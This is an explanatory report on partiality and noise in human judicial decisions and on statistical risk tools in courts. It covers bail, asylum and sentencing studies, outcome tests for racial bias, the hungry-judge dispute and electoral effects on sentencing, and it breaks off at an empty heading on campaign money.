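# Human and machine partiality in legal decisions, and when human review adds value

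## Decisions, decision-makers and the meaning of partiality

A legal decision is partial when it is influenced by a factor the law does not allow, such as the judge's mood, the defendant's race or a fee that depends on the verdict. Courts, public agencies and arbitrators have always had to guard against partiality in people. They now also make many decisions with the help of software, which has errors of its own, and they usually require a human to make the final decision. Whether this requirement improves decisions depends on what the human adds to the software's output, and researchers have reached opposite conclusions.

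Courts in the United States have for decades used statistical tools to estimate the risk a defendant poses. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) count 28 states that use them in sentencing, and a single pretrial tool covered places with more than 66 million people. Language models, AI systems that learn from text and can draft a ruling, arrived later and spread fast. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey in which more than 60 percent of the federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample responded, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), so the true share could be much higher or lower. In Brazil, the National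 Council of Justice (CNJ) counted 82 court projects that generate text, 57 that predict or classify and 17 that do both in its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025). Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026) cites council data showing that just 5.5 percent of Brazilian judges systematically disclose when they use AI.

### The decisions, and which of them anyone can check

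At a bail hearing, held within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home on a promise to return, goes home under conditions such as location monitoring, has to deposit money first, or stays in jail. By law, the judge generally considers two risks, that the defendant will miss court and that the defendant will endanger the public. Sentencing follows a conviction and involves many more considerations, including the gravity of the crime, remorse and what society thinks the offender deserves. Parole boards, whose members are typically not judges, decide when a prisoner serving an open-ended term, such as four to seven years, goes free.

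Outside criminal law, immigration judges decide whether an asylum applicant has good reason to fear persecution at home. Benefits officers decide whether a claimant meets a statute's conditions, such as being too ill to work. Civil courts decide who broke a contract and what the breach cost, and arbitrators settle such disputes privately where the parties have agreed to it.

Only some of these decisions have an outcome that anyone can check later. For example, a court can check whether a released defendant comes to court. A new arrest is a weaker check, because many crimes never reach the police and the number that do depends on police resources. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore put more trust in studies that count missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions. Even these outcomes can be observed only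 for people who were released, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

No later event shows that a sentence was just, that an award of damages was the right size or that a judge read a statute correctly. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that sentencing has several purposes, only some of which concern reoffending. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would therefore settle only part of what the sentencing judge must decide. Asylum is an intermediate case. The ruling includes a prediction, but the court rarely learns what happened to the people it sent back and can never learn what would have happened to those it let stay.

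Where there is no outcome to check, researchers instead ask whether other judges would agree, whether an appeal court reversed the decision, or whether a fact that should not matter changed the result. Bail decisions do have outcomes that researchers can check, which is a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from bail hearings.

### The machines

The simplest machines in use are points-based risk tools. Many US courts consult one of these, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), at bail hearings, and a clerk could calculate its results by hand. It uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official guidance, lists four that determine the score for missing court: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and a missed court date before that. Each factor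 carries points, and a table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A second score, also from 1 to 6, covers the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag covers violence.

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The version before the Wisconsin court displayed three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. The scores rank the defendant against a comparison group chosen by the agency that buys the tool. In the example from Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a score of 4 means that 60 percent of the group looks riskier than the defendant and 30 percent looks less risky. A high score therefore does not measure how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The defence expert in the Loomis case complained that the sentencing court did not even know whether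 the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In both tools the formula is close to a weighted sum. A trained prediction model is more flexible. A computer fits many candidate formulas to past cases and keeps the one with the smallest error. A random forest, for example, combines the results of many decision trees, while boosted trees are built in sequence so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Such models are common in research but rare in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. New York City's 2019 pretrial tool is arguably another, since Ludwig and Mullainathan, who helped develop it, estimated it with machine learning and then presented it to users as a weighted sum. The gain over older methods may be small, because flexible models do best on rich data such as images or text, and a risk tool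 typically has only a few facts about age, record and charges.

Language models take the text itself as input. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an "AI arbitrator", trained on past construction awards, for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties check the software's summaries of their submissions, then its analysis of the issues, and a human arbitrator evaluates the result and issues the award. The system had not produced an award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It produces a proposed ruling with reasons, whereas a risk tool produces a number about one future event. Most of what language models do in law therefore cannot be checked against later events.

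Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a predicted probability into a recommendation. Suppose a tool estimates that a defendant has a 35 percent chance of missing court. A county with a 30 percent threshold will recommend money bail or detention, while a county with a 40 percent threshold will recommend release, based on the same prediction. The data can't determine the right threshold, because the choice is between jailing more people who would have come back and releasing more who will not. Each jurisdiction that uses the PSA makes this choice when it writes its own table matching scores to release conditions.

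An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge at a bail hearing received the PSA's recommendation. When the judge received it, the decision differed from the recommendation in 232 of 948 cases and was more lenient in 162 of those. When the judge did not receive it, the decision still differed from what the tool would have recommended in 284 of 943 cases. Only the 232 are overrides, and that count means little without the baseline from the second group, which shows how often the judge and the tool would have disagreed anyway.

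### Noise, bias and self-interest

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases, whether they are made by different judges or by the same judge on different days. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth did, although judges received their cases more or less at random. Such differences can arise even if no judge is mistaken about any defendant, because a strict judge may mind a missed court date more than an unnecessary detention. The defendant's outcome still depends on the luck of which judge hears the case.

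Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), as described by Ludwig and Mullainathan, studied bail defendants on the borderline between release and detention. If judges applied the same standard to everyone, Black and white defendants on that borderline should be rearrested about equally often after release. The Black defendants were rearrested less often, which implies that they had to look safer than white defendants to be released.

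Self-interest is a decision-maker's personal stake in the result, such as money, re-election, promotion or a lighter workload. A judge who keeps a share of every fine has a reason to convict that is unrelated to the evidence. Software has no such stake, but its vendor has interests, and Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that these can differ from those of the court that buys the software.

The distinction between noise and bias matters for both measurement and remedies. Researchers can detect noise without knowing the right answer if two judges treat the same case differently. To show bias, they need a benchmark for what the decision should have been. A risk tool returns the same score whenever a clerk enters the same facts, so it has no noise of this kind, but it can still be consistently wrong about one group.

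### Recorded facts, private information and irrelevant cues

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a compact way to see how a judge and a risk tool can come apart. Let *Y* be the event to predict, such as a missed court date. The machine's prediction and the human's are then

$$\widehat{Y}_M = f(X) \qquad\qquad \widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$$

*X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and prior convictions, which both the machine and the judge have. *U* is private information, meaning facts that are available to the judge but missing from the machine's data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* covers cues that reach the judge but carry little or no information about *Y*, such as fatigue. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of Louisiana judges, who hand down sentences about 6 percent longer after an upset loss by Louisiana State University's football team.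 The functions *f* and *g* describe how the tool and the judge, respectively, turn their inputs into a prediction. The tool applies *f* identically every time, while a judge may weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next.

So the judge has more information than the machine but is also subject to more interference. The judge predicts better only if *U* improves the predictions more than *ε* and an unsteady *g* worsen them. This can differ between courts, judges and tools, which is one reason to expect studies to disagree.

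Nothing in a courtroom shows whether a cue belongs to *U* or to *ε*. A judge who reads remorse in a defendant's face may have learned something about the future or may have seen only nerves, and presumably feels the same sense of insight either way.

Nor does *ε* coincide with partiality. A cue belongs to *ε* because it fails to predict, whereas an influence is partial because the law forbids it, and some forbidden or contested facts predict rather well. Gender is the standard case. Tools that ignore it can overstate the risk that women will reoffend, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, yet Loomis argued that COMPAS violated due process precisely by taking gender into account. (The court upheld the use of the tool, within limits.)

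On the machine's side of the framework, bias can enter through *X* itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A tool that uses prior arrests but has no access to race must treat every arrest as equally informative, so it will overstate the risk of minority defendants. Removing race from the inputs does not correct this error and may prevent the tool from correcting it.

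The framework has no symbol for self-interest. Self-interest fits most naturally in the step after the prediction, where the judge reaches a decision, *D*, and may weigh factors other than risk. These may be lawful, such as retribution and deterrence at sentencing, or unlawful, such as the next election. An observer who sees only *D* cannot easily distinguish the influence of unlawful factors from a poor prediction.

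### Three questions, three systems

People who argue about these tools often treat three questions as one: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare these questions to the phases of a drug trial, in which a new compound must first be shown to be basically safe, then do better than a placebo or the current treatment, and finally help patients in practice. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A tool can predict well above chance and still do worse than experienced judges, and a tool that outperforms judges will not improve their decisions if they disregard it.

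The PSA shows how much the answers can differ. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, so the answer to the first question is a qualified yes. In Dane County, however, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made unaided, at least for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Giving the judge the recommendation barely changed the error rate. Other algorithms have outperformed judges elsewhere, so these results cannot be generalized to all risk tools.

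The experiment also provides the three systems needed for a full comparison. In *human alone*, the judge decides without the machine's output. In *machine alone*, the recommendation is carried out automatically. No court in the study did this, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from the records. In *human with machine*, the judge receives the recommendation and can reject it.

A single case cannot show which system would have done better, or even whether the machine made a difference. Loomis's sentencing judge cited the COMPAS result when ruling out probation, although the report containing it warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the result. That may well be true, but nobody can repeat the hearing without it to check. Dane County's random assignment addresses this by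 comparing many hearings held with the recommendation to many held without it.

Complementarity is the result that human and machine together do better than the better of the two alone. In terms of error rates,

$$\text{error}(\text{human with machine}) < \min\{\text{error}(\text{human alone}),\ \text{error}(\text{machine alone})\}$$

This test is stricter than asking whether the tool helped the judge. Suppose that in 100 cases the judge alone makes 30 errors, the tool alone makes 20, and the judge using the tool makes 25. The tool has helped the judge, but the court would have made fewer errors by relying on the tool alone. If accuracy is the only concern, human review is justified only when the judge's use of *U* improves decisions more than *ε* worsens them, which requires the judge to override the tool in the right cases.

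## Inconsistency and bias in human judging

When a court assigns cases at random, each of its judges receives, on average, the same mix of strong and weak cases. A large difference in how often two judges grant release or asylum must then come from the judges. This makes noise measurable even in asylum cases, where no later outcome shows whether a decision was right.

Some of the difference will still be luck, since one judge may happen to draw more weak cases than another. If a court grants a share *p* of its claims and a judge hears *n* of them, luck alone gives that judge's grant rate a standard deviation of

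$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a court that grants half of all claims, the standard deviation in a judge's grant rate due to chance is 5 percentage points for a judge with 100 cases and about 2 points for a judge with 500. Chance rarely moves a rate by more than twice that amount.

The difference between two judges' grant rates is the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree. If one grants 20 percent of claims and the other 50 percent, they would decide at least 30 of every 100 cases differently. They might disagree on many more, because the 20 claims the strict judge grants need not be among the 50 the lenient judge grants. Even two judges with identical rates could disagree about most of their cases. Comparing rates also misses how one judge's decisions vary from day to day.

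Comparisons between judges depend on cases being assigned at random. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (Mahari and Lera, 2024) tested this on 112,312 civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts. The cases were split into 18,355 groups by judge, decade and type of case, and only 0.7 percent of the groups departed from what random assignment would produce. Plaintiffs won about a quarter of all cases, but for 38 percent of judges the win rate differed from that baseline by more than chance would explain, on a test that should flag only about 10 percent of impartial judges. Some of this excess reflects where and when the judges sat, since the data cover the whole country and go back to 1880. For 6 to 8 percent of judges, however, the precedents they cited at the start of their careers predicted how they would rule later. Such a judge may be quite consistent,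 but decisions across the court are still noisy because they depend on which judge a litigant draws.

### Asylum decisions

The best-known measurement of inconsistency between judges is *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years. It compared judges in the same courthouse on asylum claims from 15 countries that produce many successful claims. In New York, where the average grant rate for these countries was 52 percent, one judge granted 6 percent of claims and another 91 percent. Both had heard hundreds of cases, so chance could account for only a few percentage points of the difference.

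Nationality does not explain the differences between judges either. Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5 percent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. If both judges' cases came from the same pool of Colombian claims, the two would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 claims in it. Across the Los Angeles, Miami and New York courts, about a third of roughly 74 judges had grant rates more than 50 percent above or below their own court's average. In New York, that meant a rate below 26 percent or above 78 percent.

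Differences between cities are harder to interpret because nobody assigns applicants to cities at random. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando, but the two groups may have had different claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, but that is weaker evidence of inconsistency than random assignment of cases to judges within one court provides.

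Nearly two decades later, the ranges were just as wide. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from TRAC, a nonprofit that collects immigration court records, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. Individual judges' grant rates ran from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. Part of each range comes from differences in the cases, because the figures are not adjusted for nationality and some judges hear more applicants who are detained or have no lawyer.

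Since then, asylum denials have become more common across the system. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted asylum in 5.5 percent of the cases they decided in June 2026. The Trump administration had replaced much of the bench. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges were fired or resigned, equal to 38 percent of those serving before. According to Rodriguez's *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges* (2026), San Francisco's court, long one of the most favourable to applicants, closed after a purge of its judges.

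Denial rates also rose among the judges who stayed. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start, and the median increase in the denial rate was 28 percentage points. Changes in policy, the mix of cases and perhaps judges' fear for their jobs could all have contributed.

This shift shows why low noise is not enough. When a court denies 94 percent of claims, few of its judges can be far from the average, so an applicant's result depends less on which judge hears the case. But if many of the denied applicants had good claims, the court has reduced noise while increasing bias.

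### Leniency and error

A judge's release or grant rate depends on how they read the evidence and how much risk or doubt they will accept. Two bail judges who agree about every defendant's risk will still release different numbers of defendants if they set different thresholds for acceptable risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe such differences as a preference for one type of error over another. Neither judge has misread a case, and neither is partial if the law leaves the threshold to the judge.

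Now suppose instead that both judges release 70 defendants from similar pools, and one judge's defendants commit twice as many offences before trial. A different threshold cannot explain that, because both released the same number. One judge is worse at telling who is dangerous. Bail data can therefore separate leniency from error to some extent. In Miami and Philadelphia, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found that a statistical estimate of risk matched actual misconduct about equally well for defendants whom lenient and strict judges released, which suggests that the two groups of judges were similarly skilled. (It does not follow that either group ranks defendants well.)

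Asylum law leaves less room for this defence. The statute sets one standard for everyone, and a judge has no authority to demand more proof than it requires. Two judges who grant 5 percent and 88 percent of similar claims cannot both be applying it correctly. We cannot tell from grant rates alone which of them is wrong, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warned that an unusually generous judge may be the fairest. They recommended better training and stronger appellate review rather than quotas. In a reply described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the legal scholar Stephen Legomsky also cautioned against drastic remedies and argued that we may have to tolerate some inconsistency.

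In practice, the two sources of variation mix. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that ideology can distort how judges evaluate facts and precedents, as well as which errors they prefer to risk. A judge who wants a strict result may come to see the evidence as weaker than it is.

### Racial bias in bail decisions

Judges can also agree with one another and all be biased. The simplest check for bias, the benchmark test, compares how often judges release Black and white defendants with similar charges and records. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains that this test can mislead when the researcher lacks information the judge had. If that information differs between the groups, the test may make a fair judge look biased or hide a real bias.

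The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, in which less misconduct after release in one group suggests that judges held that group to a stricter standard. However, comparing everyone who was released does not work. A judge might release all defendants with a risk below 30 percent, whatever their race. If the released white defendants have risks of 5 and 25 percent in equal numbers, their average is 15 percent. If the released Black defendants have risks of 15 and 25 percent in equal numbers, their average is 20 percent. The averages suggest that the judge favours Black defendants, although the threshold is the same for both groups. The test must instead compare defendants at the margin, whom the judge only just released.

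Random assignment offers a way to find them. Let *r* be the share of all assigned defendants whom a judge releases, and *m* the share whom the judge releases and the police then rearrest. For a lenient and a strict judge,

$$\text{rearrest rate at the margin} = \frac{m_{\text{lenient}} - m_{\text{strict}}}{r_{\text{lenient}} - r_{\text{strict}}}$$

If a lenient judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 are rearrested, while a strict judge releases 60 of 100 and 12 are rearrested, the ten additional releases produce two additional rearrests. The rearrest rate at the margin is therefore 20 percent. This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, plus some others. Researchers apply the same logic to many judges at once, separately for each race.

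Arnold and colleagues did this with about 256,000 cases from Miami and Philadelphia. The rearrest rate at the margin was 23.6 percent for white defendants and 1.4 percent for Black defendants, a gap of 22.2 percentage points. A second method, which gives every judge equal weight, put the gap at 23.1 points. So judges were jailing Black defendants who posed almost no risk of rearrest while releasing white defendants who posed a considerable risk. Comparing average rearrest rates would have missed this and, if anything, pointed slightly the other way.

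The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the data are compatible with a gap of roughly 2 to 42 points. It also comes mostly from Miami. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Online Appendix*, put the gap at 26.3 points there and 4.5 in Philadelphia, where the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether any bias existed. Miami's bail judges in the study were trial judges who covered weekend shifts and heard an average of 179 bail cases a year, while Philadelphia's were full-time specialists who heard more than 5,000.

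Inexperience fits the explanation that Arnold and colleagues favour, that judges exaggerate a real but small difference in risk between black and white defendants. Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be among the riskiest 5 percent, and a judge who thinks of the group in terms of its riskiest members will overestimate the danger from everyone else. Black and white judges showed similar bias, which makes simple hostility a less likely cause. The study found no bias against Hispanic defendants, whose risks were distributed much like those of other white defendants.

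Even a perfect outcome test would miss some discrimination. A judge who uses race as an accurate proxy for risk applies the same risk threshold to everyone and passes the test. Yet that judge may jail a Black defendant who would have behaved well, because of the group's average risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, therefore asked whether New York City judges released Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates.

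To answer this, they needed to know how many defendants of each race would misbehave if judges released everyone, which nobody can observe. They estimated it by extending the trend among the most lenient judges to an imaginary judge who releases every defendant. They then worked out what share of the defendants who would have misbehaved, and of those who would have behaved, each judge had released. The overall release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants. A gap of 4.2 points remained between defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the other 2.6 points reflected differences in risk. About 87 percent of judges contributed to the disparity. Newly appointed judges showed less disparity than the others, unlike in Miami, so experience did not obviously help.

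The main objection to the outcome test is logical: it can give the wrong answer even if researchers know the misconduct rate at the margin perfectly. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) show this in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. The error can occur when judges weigh something besides misconduct that researchers cannot see. For example, suppose a judge accepts a 20 percent risk from unemployed defendants and a 40 percent risk from those who would lose a job in jail, regardless of race, and half the defendants of each race have jobs. If many white defendants have risks near 40 percent and many Black defendants have risks near 20 percent, the white defendants at the margin will mostly be employed. They will misbehave more often than the Black defendants at the margin, so the test will indicate bias against Black defendants even though the judge applied the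 same rule to everyone. The test can also miss actual bias or get its direction wrong.

The test is valid if each judge has a single cutoff for each race and no other unseen factor shifts it. In response to an earlier version of the objection, Arnold and colleagues corrected their formal definition of bias. The original compared how a judge treats Black and white defendants who are otherwise identical, whereas the corrected one compares only defendants at the margin, who may differ in other ways. The estimates stand, but they support a narrower claim. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, explains that a gap at the margin rules out that judges are simply ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of the outcome they are legally required to consider, but does not show whether the cause is hostility, a false stereotype or some other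 systematic mistake.

How much the objection matters depends on what bail law allows. If judges may consider only the risk of flight and new crime, a judge who gives weight to a defendant's job is already departing from the law, and the gap is evidence of a problem even if race did not influence the judge. If judges may also consider how detention harms a defendant, the same gap may be legitimate. The objection applies less to the New York estimate because it does not rely on a model of how judges decide, but it also assumes that misconduct is the only legitimate reason for detention.

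### Experiments with judges

Court records rarely reveal why a judge reached a decision. Experiments can isolate a cause by giving judges the same written case with one detail changed. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recruited 167 US federal magistrate judges. One problem described a badly injured plaintiff and asked what damages to award. Half the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. The motion had no merit, and almost every judge rejected it. The judges who ruled on it still awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who never saw it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring: people's estimates shift toward a number they have seen, even when it carries no information.

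In a starker German version, *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a high number chose about eight. Many of the participants were junior lawyers rather than judges, so the size of the effect may not be the same for experienced judges.

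The magistrate judges also showed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. They read about the same lawsuit, which had gone to appeal, but different groups were told different results. When asked which result had been most likely beforehand, the judges tended to choose the one they had been told. This bias matters in negligence cases, where a judge who knows an accident happened must decide whether the defendant should have foreseen it.

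The experimental evidence on group bias is less uniform. In *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009), Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues tested 133 US trial judges. Most of the white judges, like many other Americans, associated good words more readily with white faces than with Black faces. But when a case openly stated the defendant's race, white judges treated Black and white defendants about equally. The judges may have guessed the study's purpose and taken care to avoid bias, which they have less time to do in a bail hearing lasting a few minutes. Findings from real cases are also mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several studies of court records that found judges harsher toward people outside their own group, while Mahari and Lera cite research on Indian criminal courts that found little favouritism by religion or ethnicity.

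The order of cases can also affect decisions, though it should not. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they had granted the previous one. This is probably because people expect short runs to look balanced, as a gambler expects tails after several heads, so a judge who has just granted two claims starts to doubt the third. Chen and colleagues could not fully rule out that an ordinary claim instead looks worse after a strong one.

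Unlike a difference in leniency, none of these effects can be defended as a permitted choice of threshold, because no legal philosophy makes a dice roll or the previous applicant relevant. They can also be small compared with the differences between judges. The 3.3-point effect is a small fraction of the 83-point gap between two Miami judges hearing Colombian claims.

### The "hungry judge" dispute

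*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, is the most famous evidence that irrelevant factors influence judges, and among the most disputed. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards, whose days were split into three sessions by two food breaks. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session, but the rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break. The study suggested that making a series of decisions wears judges down until they choose the easy answer of leaving the prisoner where he is, and that a meal or a rest restores them.

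This reading holds only if strong and weak cases are spread evenly through each session. Danziger and colleagues believed they were, because the order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. But people who worked in the system told Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (*Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, 2011) that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that within each prison's group, prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer, so a decline within each session would appear even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation. That answers part of the objection, but controlling for representation cannot remove every other difference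 between early and late cases.

Glöckner raised a separate problem in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016), which is that favourable rulings took longer, about seven minutes on average compared with five for rejections. If six minutes remain before lunch, a judge who glances at the next file can finish a probable rejection but will leave a probable grant until after the break. The last rulings of a session will then be mostly rejections, and the first rulings after the break will include the postponed grants. Glöckner simulated judges who planned ahead in this minimal way but never became hungry or tired, and found a decline of similar size in favourable rulings. Sessions with many quick rejections also fit in more cases, so the late positions in the data come disproportionately from those sessions.

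The size of the decline is another reason for doubt. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that if hunger changed decisions this much, its effects would be obvious in everyday life, and people would avoid scheduling anything important before lunch.

The pattern in the Israeli records is real, but it does not show that hunger or fatigue caused it. The simulation does not rule out an effect of either, since it shows only that scheduling could produce a similar curve. A convincing test would randomize the order of cases within a session. In the closest large study of hunger, *Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India* (2023), Mehmood, Seror and Chen found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer. Fasting is also a religious practice, so this result does not isolate hunger, but it makes it hard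 to maintain that hungry judges are harsh. The parole study is a poor basis for the argument that courts need AI because judges decide according to when they last ate, which Chatziathanasiou criticizes in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022).

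## Self-interest in judges, lawyers and machines

A roll of the dice or the order of the day's cases can sway judges who gain nothing from the result. A judge who faces an election, or whose town depends on fines, stands to gain from some rulings, so researchers can predict the direction of the pressure before they look at the data. To measure its effect, they need similar cases in which the judge's stake differs.

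### Elections

Elections come close to this, because a judge's stake rises and falls on a fixed calendar. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) explains why the pressure should usually produce harsher sentences. Most voters know little about a judge's record, so one publicised case can decide their view of it, and they are more likely to notice a sentence that was too light than too heavy. In 22,095 Pennsylvania cases from the 1990s, judges did become more punitive as re-election approached.

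*Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that judges in Washington State gave sentences for serious crimes that were about 10 percent longer at the end of their political cycle than at the beginning. Departures above the sentencing guidelines range increased by 50 percent, which accounts for much of the difference. Sentences fell again after the election, and judges who were not running showed no such increase.

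The effect does not appear everywhere. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states and applied one model to the severe crimes in each (assault, murder, rape and robbery). In simplified form,

$$\text{sentence} = \beta\,\frac{t}{T} + \text{judge} + \text{time} + \text{county} + \text{case details} + \text{error}$$

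Here *T* is the length of the electoral cycle and *t* is the time since the last election, so *t*/*T* rises from 0 just after one election to 1 on the day of the next one. *β* is the number of months that the approach of an election adds to a sentence. The model includes a separate term for each judge, so it compares judges with themselves at different times and separates the effect of an approaching election from differences in how strict judges are.

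The estimated increases were 3 months in North Carolina, 4.3 in Washington and 15.2 in Pennsylvania, or roughly 7, 6 and 22 percent of the average sentence for these crimes. Dippel and Poyker calculated the uncertainty in two ways, and only North Carolina's increase is statistically significant under both. None of the other states had a clear cycle. The data for Georgia and Minnesota are precise enough to rule out a cycle as large as Pennsylvania's, while those for Alabama, Colorado, Kentucky and Tennessee are too noisy to show whether there was one. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, sentences were if anything shorter near reappointment.

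Competition probably explains much of the variation, since an unopposed judge has little to fear from voters. Challengers ran in 32 percent of judicial elections in Washington and 38 percent in North Carolina, but in only 10 percent in Minnesota and 13 percent in Georgia. *Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021), a later version of the study, found that the best predictor of a sentencing cycle was whether the incumbent had a challenger.

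Electoral pressure does not always make judges harsher. After North Carolina switched from statewide to local judicial elections in 1996, Boston and Silveira found some evidence that judges from liberal districts became more lenient, while those from moderately conservative districts gave longer sentences. The argument that judges should reflect their communities might justify differences between districts, but it cannot justify giving a robber a longer sentence in October than in December because of a November election.

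Many judges would say these findings do not describe them. Susan Crawford, a trial judge in Dane County who was then running for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, said in PBS Wisconsin's *How attack ads in elections for judges can affect sentencing* that she sentences to protect the community and victims, without thinking about future attack ads. She may be right about herself, since the studies estimate averages, but a judge might not notice that her sentences had shifted by a few months.

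Appointed judges can have a similar stake if they need to be reappointed. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021) found that when an appellate judge's reappointment was near, votes for the defendant fell by about half in appeals by Black defendants before all-white panels. It found no change in other appeals and no additional effect from approaching re-election. So a personal stake may do the most harm where another bias is already present.

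Self-interest can also change how a judge uses a machine. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who received a risk tool's recommendation and faced competitive partisan elections. Their data, described in the online appendix, cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention in a fifth of the cases, and judges released about two-thirds of those defendants anyway. But just before the election, the judges who were running became much more likely than their colleagues to follow a recommendation to detain. They returned to normal soon after the vote, which is hard to explain if they had simply learned to trust the tool.

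Pretrial misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result is harder to interpret than the change in the judges' behaviour, because a study with 17 judges up for re-election could easily miss a small effect. The defendants whom the tool recommended detaining make up a fifth of the total, so if their release rate fell by 10 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by only 2 points. Even if a third of the additional detainees would have misbehaved, total misconduct would drop by less than 1 point.

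Fear of blame is a plausible motive. If a judge releases someone against the tool's recommendation and that person is then arrested for a violent crime, an opponent can use the case in a campaign advertisement. A recommendation to release may protect a judge who follows it from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. This is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. If so, an elected reviewer may decline to override a tool even when the override would be correct.

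### Campaign money and shareholdings

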